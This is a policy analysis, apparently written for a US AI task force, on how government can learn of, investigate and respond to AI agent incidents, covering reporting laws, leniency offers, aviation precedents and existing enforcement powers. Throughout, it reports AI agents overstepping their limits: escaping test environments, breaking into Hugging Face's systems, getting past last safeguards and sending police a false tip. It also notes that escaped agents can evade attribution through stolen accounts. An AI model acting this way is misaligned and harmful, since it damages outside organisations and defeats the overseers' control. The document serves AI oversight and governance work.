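Covering tests and internal use is the easiest to defend because it places little burden on developers beyond writing the reports. Reporting near-misses would be more burdensome unless companies could group them.

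Of the items on the list, independent investigations probably have the most serious drawbacks. Investigators would need access to unreleased models, private code and security logs, all of which would be valuable to a rival or a foreign government. Few people outside the large developers know how to do this work, and some who do depend on those developers for contracts. An investigation could also slow repairs if engineers have to spend time answering questions or leave the system unchanged.

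These are good arguments for investigating rarely, but weaker ones for never investigating, because OpenAI has already let in an outside evaluator without obvious disaster. Officials could require investigations only when an agent enters somebody else's system or gets past its last safeguard. The company could fix urgent problems while investigators work from copies of the evidence. The threshold matters because investigating every near-miss would occupy the available investigators for years.

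Attribution would have helped in Philadelphia, where the police couldn't tell from the form that the witness was a program. One method is for an agent to identify itself to each website it visits with a digital signature that others can't easily forge. The website's owner could then block the agent or call the company that runs it. But this kind of label works best for agents that behave. An agent that has escaped its controls may use a stolen account or another company's server, and criminals running open models won't add a label at all. Websites might also block every labeled agent, including those that people use to book doctor's appointments, which would give companies a reason to resist labeling.

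A narrower version would avoid most of these drawbacks. Developers could route all internet traffic from their tests through a few known addresses and record which agent used which address and when. Someone who notices strange visits could then get an answer within hours. This would cover an agent that ends up on a police website through one of those addresses, but not one that finds another route to the internet.

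Preserving test logs raises fewer problems than preserving customers' conversations. If each of Anthropic's 141,000 cybersecurity tests had left ten megabytes of logs, the total would be about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, so storage is no excuse for losing such records. Keeping every customer's conversations would be riskier, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and both thieves and lawyers would try to obtain a large archive of those conversations. A rule could require companies to keep full logs of tests and internal use for about a year, and let them delete ordinary customers' records unless an alarm has gone off.

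The easy part of the last recommendation is asking a company for a repair plan and a date, and the EU's rules already mention corrective measures. Sharing lessons is harder, because a description of how an agent escaped may help someone else's agent do the same, and a developer may not want its rivals to know how its test environments work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several other groups who could use such information, including people who evaluate safeguards and insurers estimating risks. They don't need the exact commands, and a short public summary naming the type of safeguard that failed would be enough for many of them. The detailed version could go only to developers who use the same tools.

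## Reports from attacked organizations and legal protection for those who report

Hospitals, utilities, banks and other organizations attacked with AI can report the attacks to the government, separately from AI companies' reports about their own models. When an attacker runs an open model on private hardware, the attacked organization's report may be the only one the government gets.

Attacked organizations and AI developers have different information about an attack. A water utility can tell officials which machine an intruder entered, what the intruder changed and which internet address the commands came from. It often can't tell whether an AI model wrote the commands, let alone which one. Thousands of varied commands arriving faster than anyone could type are a hint of AI use, but ordinary hacking tools are fast too. If AI developers get the address quickly, one of them may find it in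 its records and close the attacker's account.

The attacked organization may also be the first to disclose an incident. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in five days before OpenAI did. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), Hugging Face said that an intrusion driven by an autonomous AI agent had reached its production systems, some internal datasets and some service credentials.

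### The meeting of 12 November

At its 12 November meeting, the task force discussed encouraging operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same account and attributes it to an administration spokesperson. Reuters described possible approaches but reported no new rule or legal protection, and it did not name an AI-powered attack on any of these sectors.

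Operators have good reason to worry about reporting attacks. A bank that admits it left a server unpatched for six months may face questions or legal action from its regulator, customers and shareholders. Two federal laws deal with parts of this problem, but one has not fully taken effect and the other expires on 11 December.

### The 2022 law on reporting attacks

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It will require covered organizations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred. Organizations that pay a ransom will have to report the payment within 24 hours, even if their systems are still down.

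The duty to report cannot take effect until CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. A major federal rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so even if the government published this one on 14 December, the duty would start no earlier than 12 February, the task force's own likely deadline.

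CISA estimated that the 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organizations. The proposal defined reportable incidents by the damage done, whatever the cause, so an attack by an AI agent would qualify like any other. The final rule may be narrower, because many commenters asked CISA to cover less, reduce the burden and match other federal reporting rules. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

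For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Banks and hospitals must report to their own regulators, but a report held by a banking regulator does little to help a power company facing the same attacker.

CISA released a more detailed reporting form on 9 November, with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. The form describes the intruder's behavior in terms from a standard catalog of attack methods. None of the new questions that Mascellino describes is about AI. If the task force wants to count AI-powered attacks, it could ask CISA to add questions about signs of an AI agent and the evidence for them.

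In CIRCIA, Congress also addressed victims' fear of lawsuits. Nobody can use a victim's report as evidence in court or sue a victim for filing it, and regulators generally can't penalize a company based on information they got only from the report. These protections don't cover the underlying facts, so a patient whose records were stolen can still sue the hospital and demand logs and emails that predate the report.

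CIRCIA would do less about incidents that AI companies cause. A large developer might well count as a covered technology company when it is attacked. But when its agent breaks into another organization's network, the duty to report falls mainly on the organization that was attacked. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a campaign to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency, in order to protect models and data centers from attack. That designation would clarify developers' position as victims, but it would not oblige them to report what their agents do to others.

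### The 2015 law on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack comes from or a pattern in a malicious file, with one another and with the government, but it doesn't require anyone to report anything. The act protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust suits, and shields their defensive monitoring from wiretap rules.

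If a bank spots an AI agent trying stolen passwords on its payment system, the act allows it to send the agent's address and methods to 50 other banks within minutes. Without the act, the bank's lawyers may first want to know whether monitoring the traffic was legal and whether competitors may coordinate in this way. Constantin writes that without the law "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". The protection is narrow, and it would not stop customers from suing if the agent emptied their accounts.

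As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not extended the law past 11 December. The original authority expired at the end of September 2025, and short-term funding bills have revived it since. The latest, signed on 2 September 2026, set the current expiry date. The law has lapsed twice, and on 23 November it was still heading for a third lapse, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). If it lapses again, earlier sharing stays protected.

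Senator Rand Paul is the main obstacle to renewing the law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that renewal has support from both parties, and that a House committee voted unanimously to extend the law through 2035. But Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't allow a long extension without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

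Three dozen business groups are pressing Congress to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law before the deadline, citing AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They want a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

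A lapse probably wouldn't stop information sharing immediately. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" during the year of short extensions, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. The task force needs those organizations most, since established members already know whom to call.

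Daniel also thinks the law could cover much of what is needed for AI but would benefit from new definitions, such as one for distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a copycat model on another model's answers. He wants Congress to renew the current text for a medium term and use the time to update it. This seems better than keeping the 2015 definitions until 2035 or debating renewal every three months.

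### The offer to AI companies

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes how the administration embraced legal liability in October as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, task force officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report critical security incidents voluntarily. The officials reportedly said that the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

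The White House does not appear to have published this recommendation, and Emergent's account of it deserves some caution. Emergent sells AI tools for building software, and its article gives the meeting date as 14 November, a Saturday, but also says the meeting was on a Thursday, which would be the 12th. The accounts based on Reuters describe legal protection only for critical infrastructure operators, and mention AI developers in connection with reporting standards. The task force may have discussed protection for both groups, but the offer to AI companies is much less certain than the discussion about operators.

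If Emergent is right, the offer covers AI companies that come forward voluntarily. It is unclear whether that means only the companies that signed the accord, all developers, or also businesses that run agents built by others. The incidents must be "critical", a word the article doesn't define, so the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed might not qualify. The article mentions no deadline for reporting, no duty to fix the problem and no exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing. The timing would vary by agency.

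The recommendation can't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. An agency can decide not to use its own powers against a company, but California's attorney general could still enforce California's law. A business hacked by an AI agent could still sue, and federal leniency would give the judge no reason to dismiss the case. The proposed class action over the Hugging Face break-in would still go ahead. Congress, unlike the task force, could take away some of these claims.

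Advice to agencies offers much less protection than a safe harbor, although Emergent uses that term for the arrangement. A company's lawyer would want each agency's promise in writing before the company reported anything embarrassing.

A 2002 law might give AI companies more protection than the recommendation does. Mascellino notes that information that organizations voluntarily submit to CISA can qualify for the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which is based on that law. Qualifying information is exempt from public records requests. If the organization submitted it in good faith, neither the government nor a private plaintiff can use it directly in a civil case without the organization's consent.

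The information must concern the security of critical infrastructure and generally has to go to Homeland Security. A developer could probably use the program if its agent had entered a power company's network, but probably not if the agent had sent police a false tip. A report sent only to Emil Michael's office at the Pentagon might not qualify either. The task force could ask CISA to state which AI incidents are eligible, which would not require a new law.

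| Protection | Who can use it | What it limits | What it leaves open | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (2022) | Infrastructure operators that report attacks | Use of the report in court or by regulators | Cases built on other evidence | Final rule under White House review when last reported |
| Information-sharing act (2015) | Companies that share technical threat information | Lawsuits over sharing and monitoring | Lawsuits over the breach itself | Expires 11 December unless Congress renews it |
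| Protected information program (2002) | Those who voluntarily give Homeland Security information on infrastructure security | Public disclosure and direct use in civil cases | Evidence from other sources | In force |
| November recommendation | AI companies that report critical incidents, by Emergent's account | Action by federal agencies that follow it | States, private plaintiffs and agencies that decline | No published text |

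### A candid report is also evidence

Hoefer warns that a useful incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Suppose a developer tells the government that an alarm sounded on 3 March, that two engineers judged it false, and that the agent kept running until 12 March and copied records from a clinic. Officials would learn from the report that a second team should check dismissed alarms, but the clinic's lawyer could also use it to show that the developer had nine days' warning.

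A cautious company would instead write, "On 12 March we identified unusual activity and acted promptly." That could be true, but officials would learn almost nothing from it.

Involving lawyers doesn't reliably keep a company's candid account of a breach private. After a breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank had a security firm investigate under the direction of its outside lawyers. A federal court still ordered the bank to give the firm's report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. A company can avoid this by asking its investigators to write less down, but that makes the breach harder to learn from.

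Companies can also avoid calling anything an incident. According to a note from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, many companies gather user complaints, bug reports and model flaws without describing them as harm. The note suggests that product liability for software may make it even harder for companies to collect incidents openly.

The government can respond by protecting the report or by waiving penalties for the conduct it describes. CIRCIA protects the report, so a plaintiff can't quote it but can still prove the same facts from the company's logs. A waiver spares the company the fine, however strong the other evidence is. The November recommendation seems closer to a waiver, at least for federal regulators. Aviation uses both approaches, with strict conditions.

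### How aviation handles confessions

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

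The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. The FAA still pays for the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Suppose a pilot who has permission to climb to 10,000 feet misreads an instrument and climbs to 11,000. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts read it, call the pilot if they have questions, remove the identifying details, and return a dated receipt. They can then warn other pilots about the confusing instrument. FAA rules bar the agency from using the report against the pilot, though it may still learn of the mistake from radar records. In that case it can find that the pilot broke the rules, but the pilot shows the receipt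 and avoids a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

If a report describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still on it.

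These conditions would exclude some of the best-known AI cases of 2026. The Hugging Face break-in harmed an outside company and looks more like an accident than a misread instrument. Anthropic's false murder tip comes closer to qualifying, but the company would have had to report it within ten days of learning of the error in late September, and the police could have argued that it should have known in July. The aviation model would best fit a case in which the last barrier in a test environment stopped an agent. But the November offer apparently concerns "critical" incidents, the kind most carefully excluded from the aviation model.

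Anonymizing reports would also work badly for AI. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, so removing a name and flight number from a report hides who made a mistake. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so any competitor could identify the developer from a description of an agent escaping from an unusual test.

The larger difference is that aviation's voluntary reporting system supplements compulsory ones. Airlines must report accidents, federal investigators examine them, and thousands of rules restrict what pilots may do, so pilots value having a small breach forgiven. AI developers face few detailed federal rules, so the government has fewer penalties to waive, and the lawsuits they fear are mostly outside its control. Pilots may also die from a danger they ignore, which gives them a reason to be candid that AI companies don't have.

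The FAA's separate program for companies is a closer match. An airline that discloses its own violation can avoid a fine, but generally only if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reported it before the FAA found out, stopped it at once, and carries out a repair that the FAA accepts. The FAA knows which airline is reporting. Most of these terms could be offered to AI developers unchanged, and the repair condition would fill one of the gaps in the November account.

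NASA's independence would be worth copying too. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a national AI incident hub, modeled partly on the FAA's reporting system and probably run by NIST. The hub would accept confidential reports and let only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems. NIST writes standards and doesn't punish anyone, so companies might trust it more than an enforcement agency. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also treats the choice between a regulator and a nonregulator as important to the design.

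A confidential channel would still need to be backed by mandatory reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, distinguishes mandatory reports, voluntary reports, and reports from citizens, including journalists and watchdog groups. A sensible division would require reports of serious harm to outsiders by law, protect companies that voluntarily report near-misses, and let the public report what companies overlook. California already does some of this through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which offers a confidential portal for reports from developers and the public.

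### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The offer of leniency came during a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation, begun in the summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that later in October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models.

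The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, and Emergent lists him among those at the November meeting. The task force is therefore asking AI companies to volunteer their failures while one of its leaders runs an agency demanding documents about them. The task force has not announced any rule against passing reports from Michael's system to Ferguson's investigators. Without such a rule, a company has to assume anything it tells Michael could reach the FTC.

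Offering leniency while threatening subpoenas isn't necessarily hypocritical. The threat can make the offer more attractive, since a company that expects investigators to get the documents anyway loses less by coming forward. Prosecutors often work this way. But the offer has to be more definite than the threat, and at present it is less definite, because no text of the leniency promise has been published, while a subpoena has a deadline and a court can enforce it.

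The FTC could fix part of this problem with a policy statement that it won't use a voluntary incident report as evidence against the company that filed it. The current investigation could continue, because its subpoenas concern existing documents. There is also little reason for a policy meant to encourage new reports to cover the summer's incidents, which are already public. Companies would still take a risk by reporting, because the agency could withdraw the statement, but the risk would be smaller than it is now.

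### Does protection reward negligence?

One objection to leniency is that it makes carelessness cheaper. Suppose good monitoring would cost a developer $20 million a year and prevent most of its agents' escapes. If regulators forgive every escape the company reports, it can skip the monitoring and report escapes when they happen. A rival that paid for monitoring would spend $20 million more a year without reducing its penalties.

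Supporters of a safe harbor can reply that it can exclude companies that acted recklessly by ignoring a serious risk they knew about. It can also exclude companies that concealed information, for example by deleting logs, delaying a report until after a product launch, or leaving out the worst facts. The Justice Department has a similar policy for corporate crime. It generally declines to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses an offense, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the offense.

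I think this reply works, but it creates another problem. OpenAI reportedly ignored staff concerns before the Hugging Face break-in, and any company in that position would know that ignoring warnings looks reckless. If a company loses its protection by mentioning those warnings in a report, it will be tempted to leave them out, and officials will miss the fact that would be most useful to other developers.

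An agency could deal with this by judging recklessness only on evidence from outside the report, such as emails and logs. A company would then be no worse off for describing the warnings it ignored, and would lose its protection if it hid them. Investigators who had read the report would still know where to look for such evidence, so the arrangement works best if different people handle the reports and the penalties.

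Victims should keep their right to compensation even when the developer has been frank with the government. A clinic whose records an agent copied, for example, should not have to pay for the damage itself. Lawsuits are a poor way to find out what went wrong. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026, with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist) points out that most end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation. It proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, that would enforce standards and have the companies review one another's incidents. Each company would stand to lose money if the others were careless, so it would have a reason to ask hard questions. But the companies might also agree to be lenient with one another, so the government would still need to see the results.

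The reported period of leniency lasts only 12 months, so an incident reported in October 2027 could lead to an enforcement decision in 2028, after the period has ended. Unless each agency promises that reports filed during the 12 months will stay protected afterwards, companies will have less and less reason to report incidents as the period nears its end.

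## Whether existing legal powers are enough

Leniency works only on companies that come forward. If a developer keeps quiet about a runaway agent, deletes the logs and carries on, the government needs a way to compel it to cooperate. The charter tells the task force to improve the government's response under existing authorities, so any power to compel a developer has to come from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, most of them long before people used chatbots.

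In a serious incident, the government would need to do six things:

1. Learn that it happened.
2. Compel the company to hand over records.
3. Investigate independently, without depending on the company's own account.
4. Warn others who may be at risk.
5. Stop a dangerous deployment, including a model that the company runs only internally.
6. Punish concealment.

Issuing a warning takes the least legal power, because any agency can do it. The main difficulty is confidentiality. Laws that let officials demand information usually also restrict its disclosure, so officials may have to leave trade secrets out of the warning.

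### The Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by other benefits. A developer that advertises sealed test environments after its agents have escaped twice risks a deception case. One that releases unmonitored agents onto the internet risks an unfairness case. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed in a case against the Wyndham hotel chain that the commission can treat careless cybersecurity as unfair.

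The commission's power to investigate is broader than its power to punish. It can demand documents and testimony from most companies, and a court can enforce the demand. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the commission may require reports just to check that a company is obeying the law, as long as the demand is relevant, reasonably specific and within the agency's authority. In the 1970s the commission made hundreds of large manufacturers file annual reports on each line of their business, and an appeals court upheld the requirement.

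Andrew Ferguson could probably order the six companies that signed the accord to report regularly on their control incidents. Federal paperwork law generally requires White House approval for an agency to put identical questions to ten or more companies, so an order to six falls below that threshold. An order requiring notice within hours would be more novel, and a company might challenge it.

Courts have narrowed the Federal Trade Commission's remedies. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission can't use its main route to federal court to recover money for victims. The commission also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In 2018, an appeals court threw out its order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the requirement to run a "reasonable" security program was too vague to enforce. The commission can ask a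 judge for an emergency injunction. But another appeals court held in 2019 that it must show the company is breaking the law or is about to, so an escape that ended last month may not qualify.

### The Defense Production Act and the order of 2023

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony from anyone when necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. Willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but the prison term would presumably matter to its executives.

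President Joe Biden used this power in October 2023, when he ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

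Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Commerce began collecting information in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly notifications, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the act allowed the reporting requirement.

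The order would have been of limited use in the summer of 2026 because it mainly required companies to report on their plans, security and test results. A company could have complied fully without telling anyone that its agent had broken into a server. But a president could use the same power to require incident reports, and this is the most direct way to get them without Congress.

Critics of Biden's order argued that the Defense Production Act exists to make sure industry can supply the country's defense, and doesn't let the government supervise commercial software. The administration answered that it couldn't judge the defense industry without knowing whether the models were safe and reliable. A rule limited to incidents that threaten critical infrastructure or military systems would be easier to defend than one that covered false tips to the police. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges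 no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The power, like most of the act, also expires unless Congress renews it.

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer. Its main hacking provisions require intentional access without authorization. That requirement suits the prosecution of a thief but is hard to apply to a runaway AI agent. The agent isn't a person, and researchers who told it to attack a practice target didn't intend it to attack a real company. Prosecutors would have a better case if the researchers learned where the agent was and let it continue.

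The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held that this didn't violate the act's ban on exceeding authorized access, which covers only parts of a system that are off limits to the user. By that reasoning, an AI agent that misuses a login its operator gave it may be doing something that wouldn't violate the act even if a person did it.

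A criminal investigation is still useful because prosecutors can get subpoenas and search warrants. A warrant requires probable cause to believe that there is evidence of a crime. A break-in by an unknown intruder looks like a crime, so the FBI can seek a warrant before it knows whether the intruder was an AI agent.

Criminal law is strongest against a cover-up. Anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one they only expect, faces up to 20 years in prison. Lying to federal officials carries up to five years. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstruction and of concealing a felony after he hid a data breach from the FTC, which was already investigating the company over an earlier one. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. The case is relevant to AI developers now under FTC investigation. But where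 no investigation is open and no law requires a report, a company that says nothing usually commits no crime.

### Export controls and emergency powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before goods, software or technology leave the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export. Officials can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, and Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual rules on court review. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

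Export controls are probably the government's most frightening power over a developer with foreign customers, and Emil Michael has already threatened to use them. In response to the June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. But export controls don't require a company to stop using a model in the United States. They also do little about open models, because published technology generally falls outside them.

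The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, and demand full records of them. He must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The law works against a foreign hacking group that rents computing power from an American company, but it is poorly suited to an American developer whose AI agent breaks into another American company.

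Courts have enforced the act's limits. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, partly because Congress had exempted informational materials and personal communications. An AI company could make a similar argument about a chatbot, though nobody knows whether it would win. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorize tariffs, even though it lets the president "regulate" imports.

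### Government contracts

A government buyer can require nearly anything that a seller will agree to. Pentagon contracts already require many suppliers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days, and give investigators access on request. An AI contract could apply the same requirements to control incidents. A contractor that lies to get paid can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

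The limitation is that a company can decline the contract. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). Even the full amount would be only about 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, so such a company might prefer to lose the sale.

Courts also limit how far the government can use contracts to regulate its suppliers. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that federal purchasing law probably didn't let Biden require contractors' workers to be vaccinated. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that officials can't end a contract to punish the contractor for speaking out. A clause about models sold to the government is safe, but courts might reject one that covers every experiment in the company's laboratory.

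### What each power can do

| Need | FTC Act | Defense Production Act | Computer-crime and obstruction law | Export controls | Emergency economic powers | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the incident | Possible, by ordering regular reports | Possible, by ordering reports; no such order now | No duty to report | Only matters tied to exports | Only foreign dealings | Contractors, if the contract requires it |
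| Compel records | Yes | Yes, for national defense | Yes, in a criminal investigation | Export records | Records of foreign dealings | Contractors, if the contract requires it |
| Investigate independently | Documents and testimony | Inspection of premises and property; untested for AI | Yes, with a warrant for searches | Exports only | Foreign dealings only | If the contract allows it |
| Warn others | Yes, within secrecy rules | Yes, within secrecy rules | Yes, within secrecy rules | Yes, within secrecy rules | Yes | Yes, within the contract |
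| Stop a deployment | If a judge agrees | No clear power | Seizure of equipment in some cases | Foreign access only | If a foreign interest is involved | The government's own use |
| Punish concealment | If it deceives consumers | If the company defies an order | Lies and destroyed evidence | Lies about exports | If the company defies an order | Lies to get paid |

### The Hugging Face breach, with a less helpful company

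After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed the break-in, quarantined the model and let in an outside evaluator. Another developer's agents could do the same thing in spring 2027, and that developer might take none of these steps.

No federal law clearly requires the developer to report the break-in, and the states' thresholds are too high to cover it, so the government has to wait for the victim to notice. This gap exists because nobody has issued an order, and the president or the FTC could largely close it under existing law.

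The government's powers are much stronger once the victim calls the FBI. Agents can trace the intruder's address to the developer and subpoena the logs. The FTC can also demand documents and testimony, although a company can delay by disputing the scope of the demands for weeks or months. CISA and the FBI can start warning other software hosts on the first day.

An independent investigation is harder. Investigators can read the logs and question engineers under oath, but to find out why the agent escaped, they may have to rerun the same model in the same test environment. The Defense Production Act's power to inspect property might cover that, but nobody has tried to use it this way. The government also needs people who can do the work. Rosen and O'Brien recommend a reserve corps of AI security experts who already hold clearances, so that agencies can call them in during an emergency without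 waiting to hire them.

Meanwhile, the developer keeps the model running because it is writing code for the next one. Officials could do little to stop this through export controls, emergency powers or procurement, because the model is American, has no outside users and isn't part of a government contract. Federal agents might seize a server as evidence, but the developer could have copies of the weights on a hundred others. The FTC could ask a judge for an emergency order, but it would have to show that an internal experiment is a commercial practice likely to injure consumers, and that the violation is continuing or about to happen. A judge might agree, but officials would be unwise to rely on that while an AI agent is loose.

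Whether officials could punish the company for staying silent about the incident would depend on what it did. Deleting logs after the FBI called would be a serious crime, but never mentioning the incident probably wouldn't be.

### Is this enough?

The White House previously thought existing agencies could regulate AI. In its spring 2026 national policy framework, it told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to *A view from DC*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

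There is a good case that existing powers are enough. The FTC could send an order next week, whereas a new law might take a year to pass and another year to take effect. Existing laws also don't depend on a definition of a frontier model that may soon be out of date. The government rarely has to use its formal powers, because companies with foreign customers, federal contracts and listed shares have a lot to lose by defying it. When officials wanted two Anthropic models restricted in June, they got more than they asked for, and OpenAI quarantined its own model without an order. On this view, the government is short of investigators and clear procedures rather than legal powers, and a new statute wouldn't supply either by itself.

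The weakness of this case is that it relies on companies giving in. A threat to block exports works until a company sues. The government then has to defend using a trade law to manage a domestic safety problem. The Supreme Court has said since 2022 that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Shutting down a leading AI model might well be such a decision, so the government could lose in court during the emergency.

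Improvised powers are also unfair to companies. A developer facing an export ban doesn't know what standard it failed to meet, what would satisfy officials, or whether a rival would get the same treatment. A law could set a standard for emergency orders, limit how long they last, and give the company a quick hearing before a judge.

Safety groups and at least one large developer are calling for a law. On 16 September, a coalition sent the Senate a letter asking for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, as well as evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it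 adjourns*). Whatever OpenAI's motives, its request makes it hard to argue that the whole industry considers present law sufficient.

On balance, existing powers are enough to get records and punish lies, and could be enough to learn about incidents if Trump or Ferguson issued a reporting order. They are not enough to stop an American company's internal model. The task force could recommend issuing the reporting order now and seeking a narrow emergency power from Congress later. This recommendation would fit its charter, which limits the task force's own actions to "existing authorities" but doesn't prevent it from telling the president which powers are missing.

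### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several new powers. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The summer's break-ins prompted blunter proposals. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Framework (2026), a policy podcast, identifies it as the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill is meant to supply the power missing from the Hugging Face example. By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to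 *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

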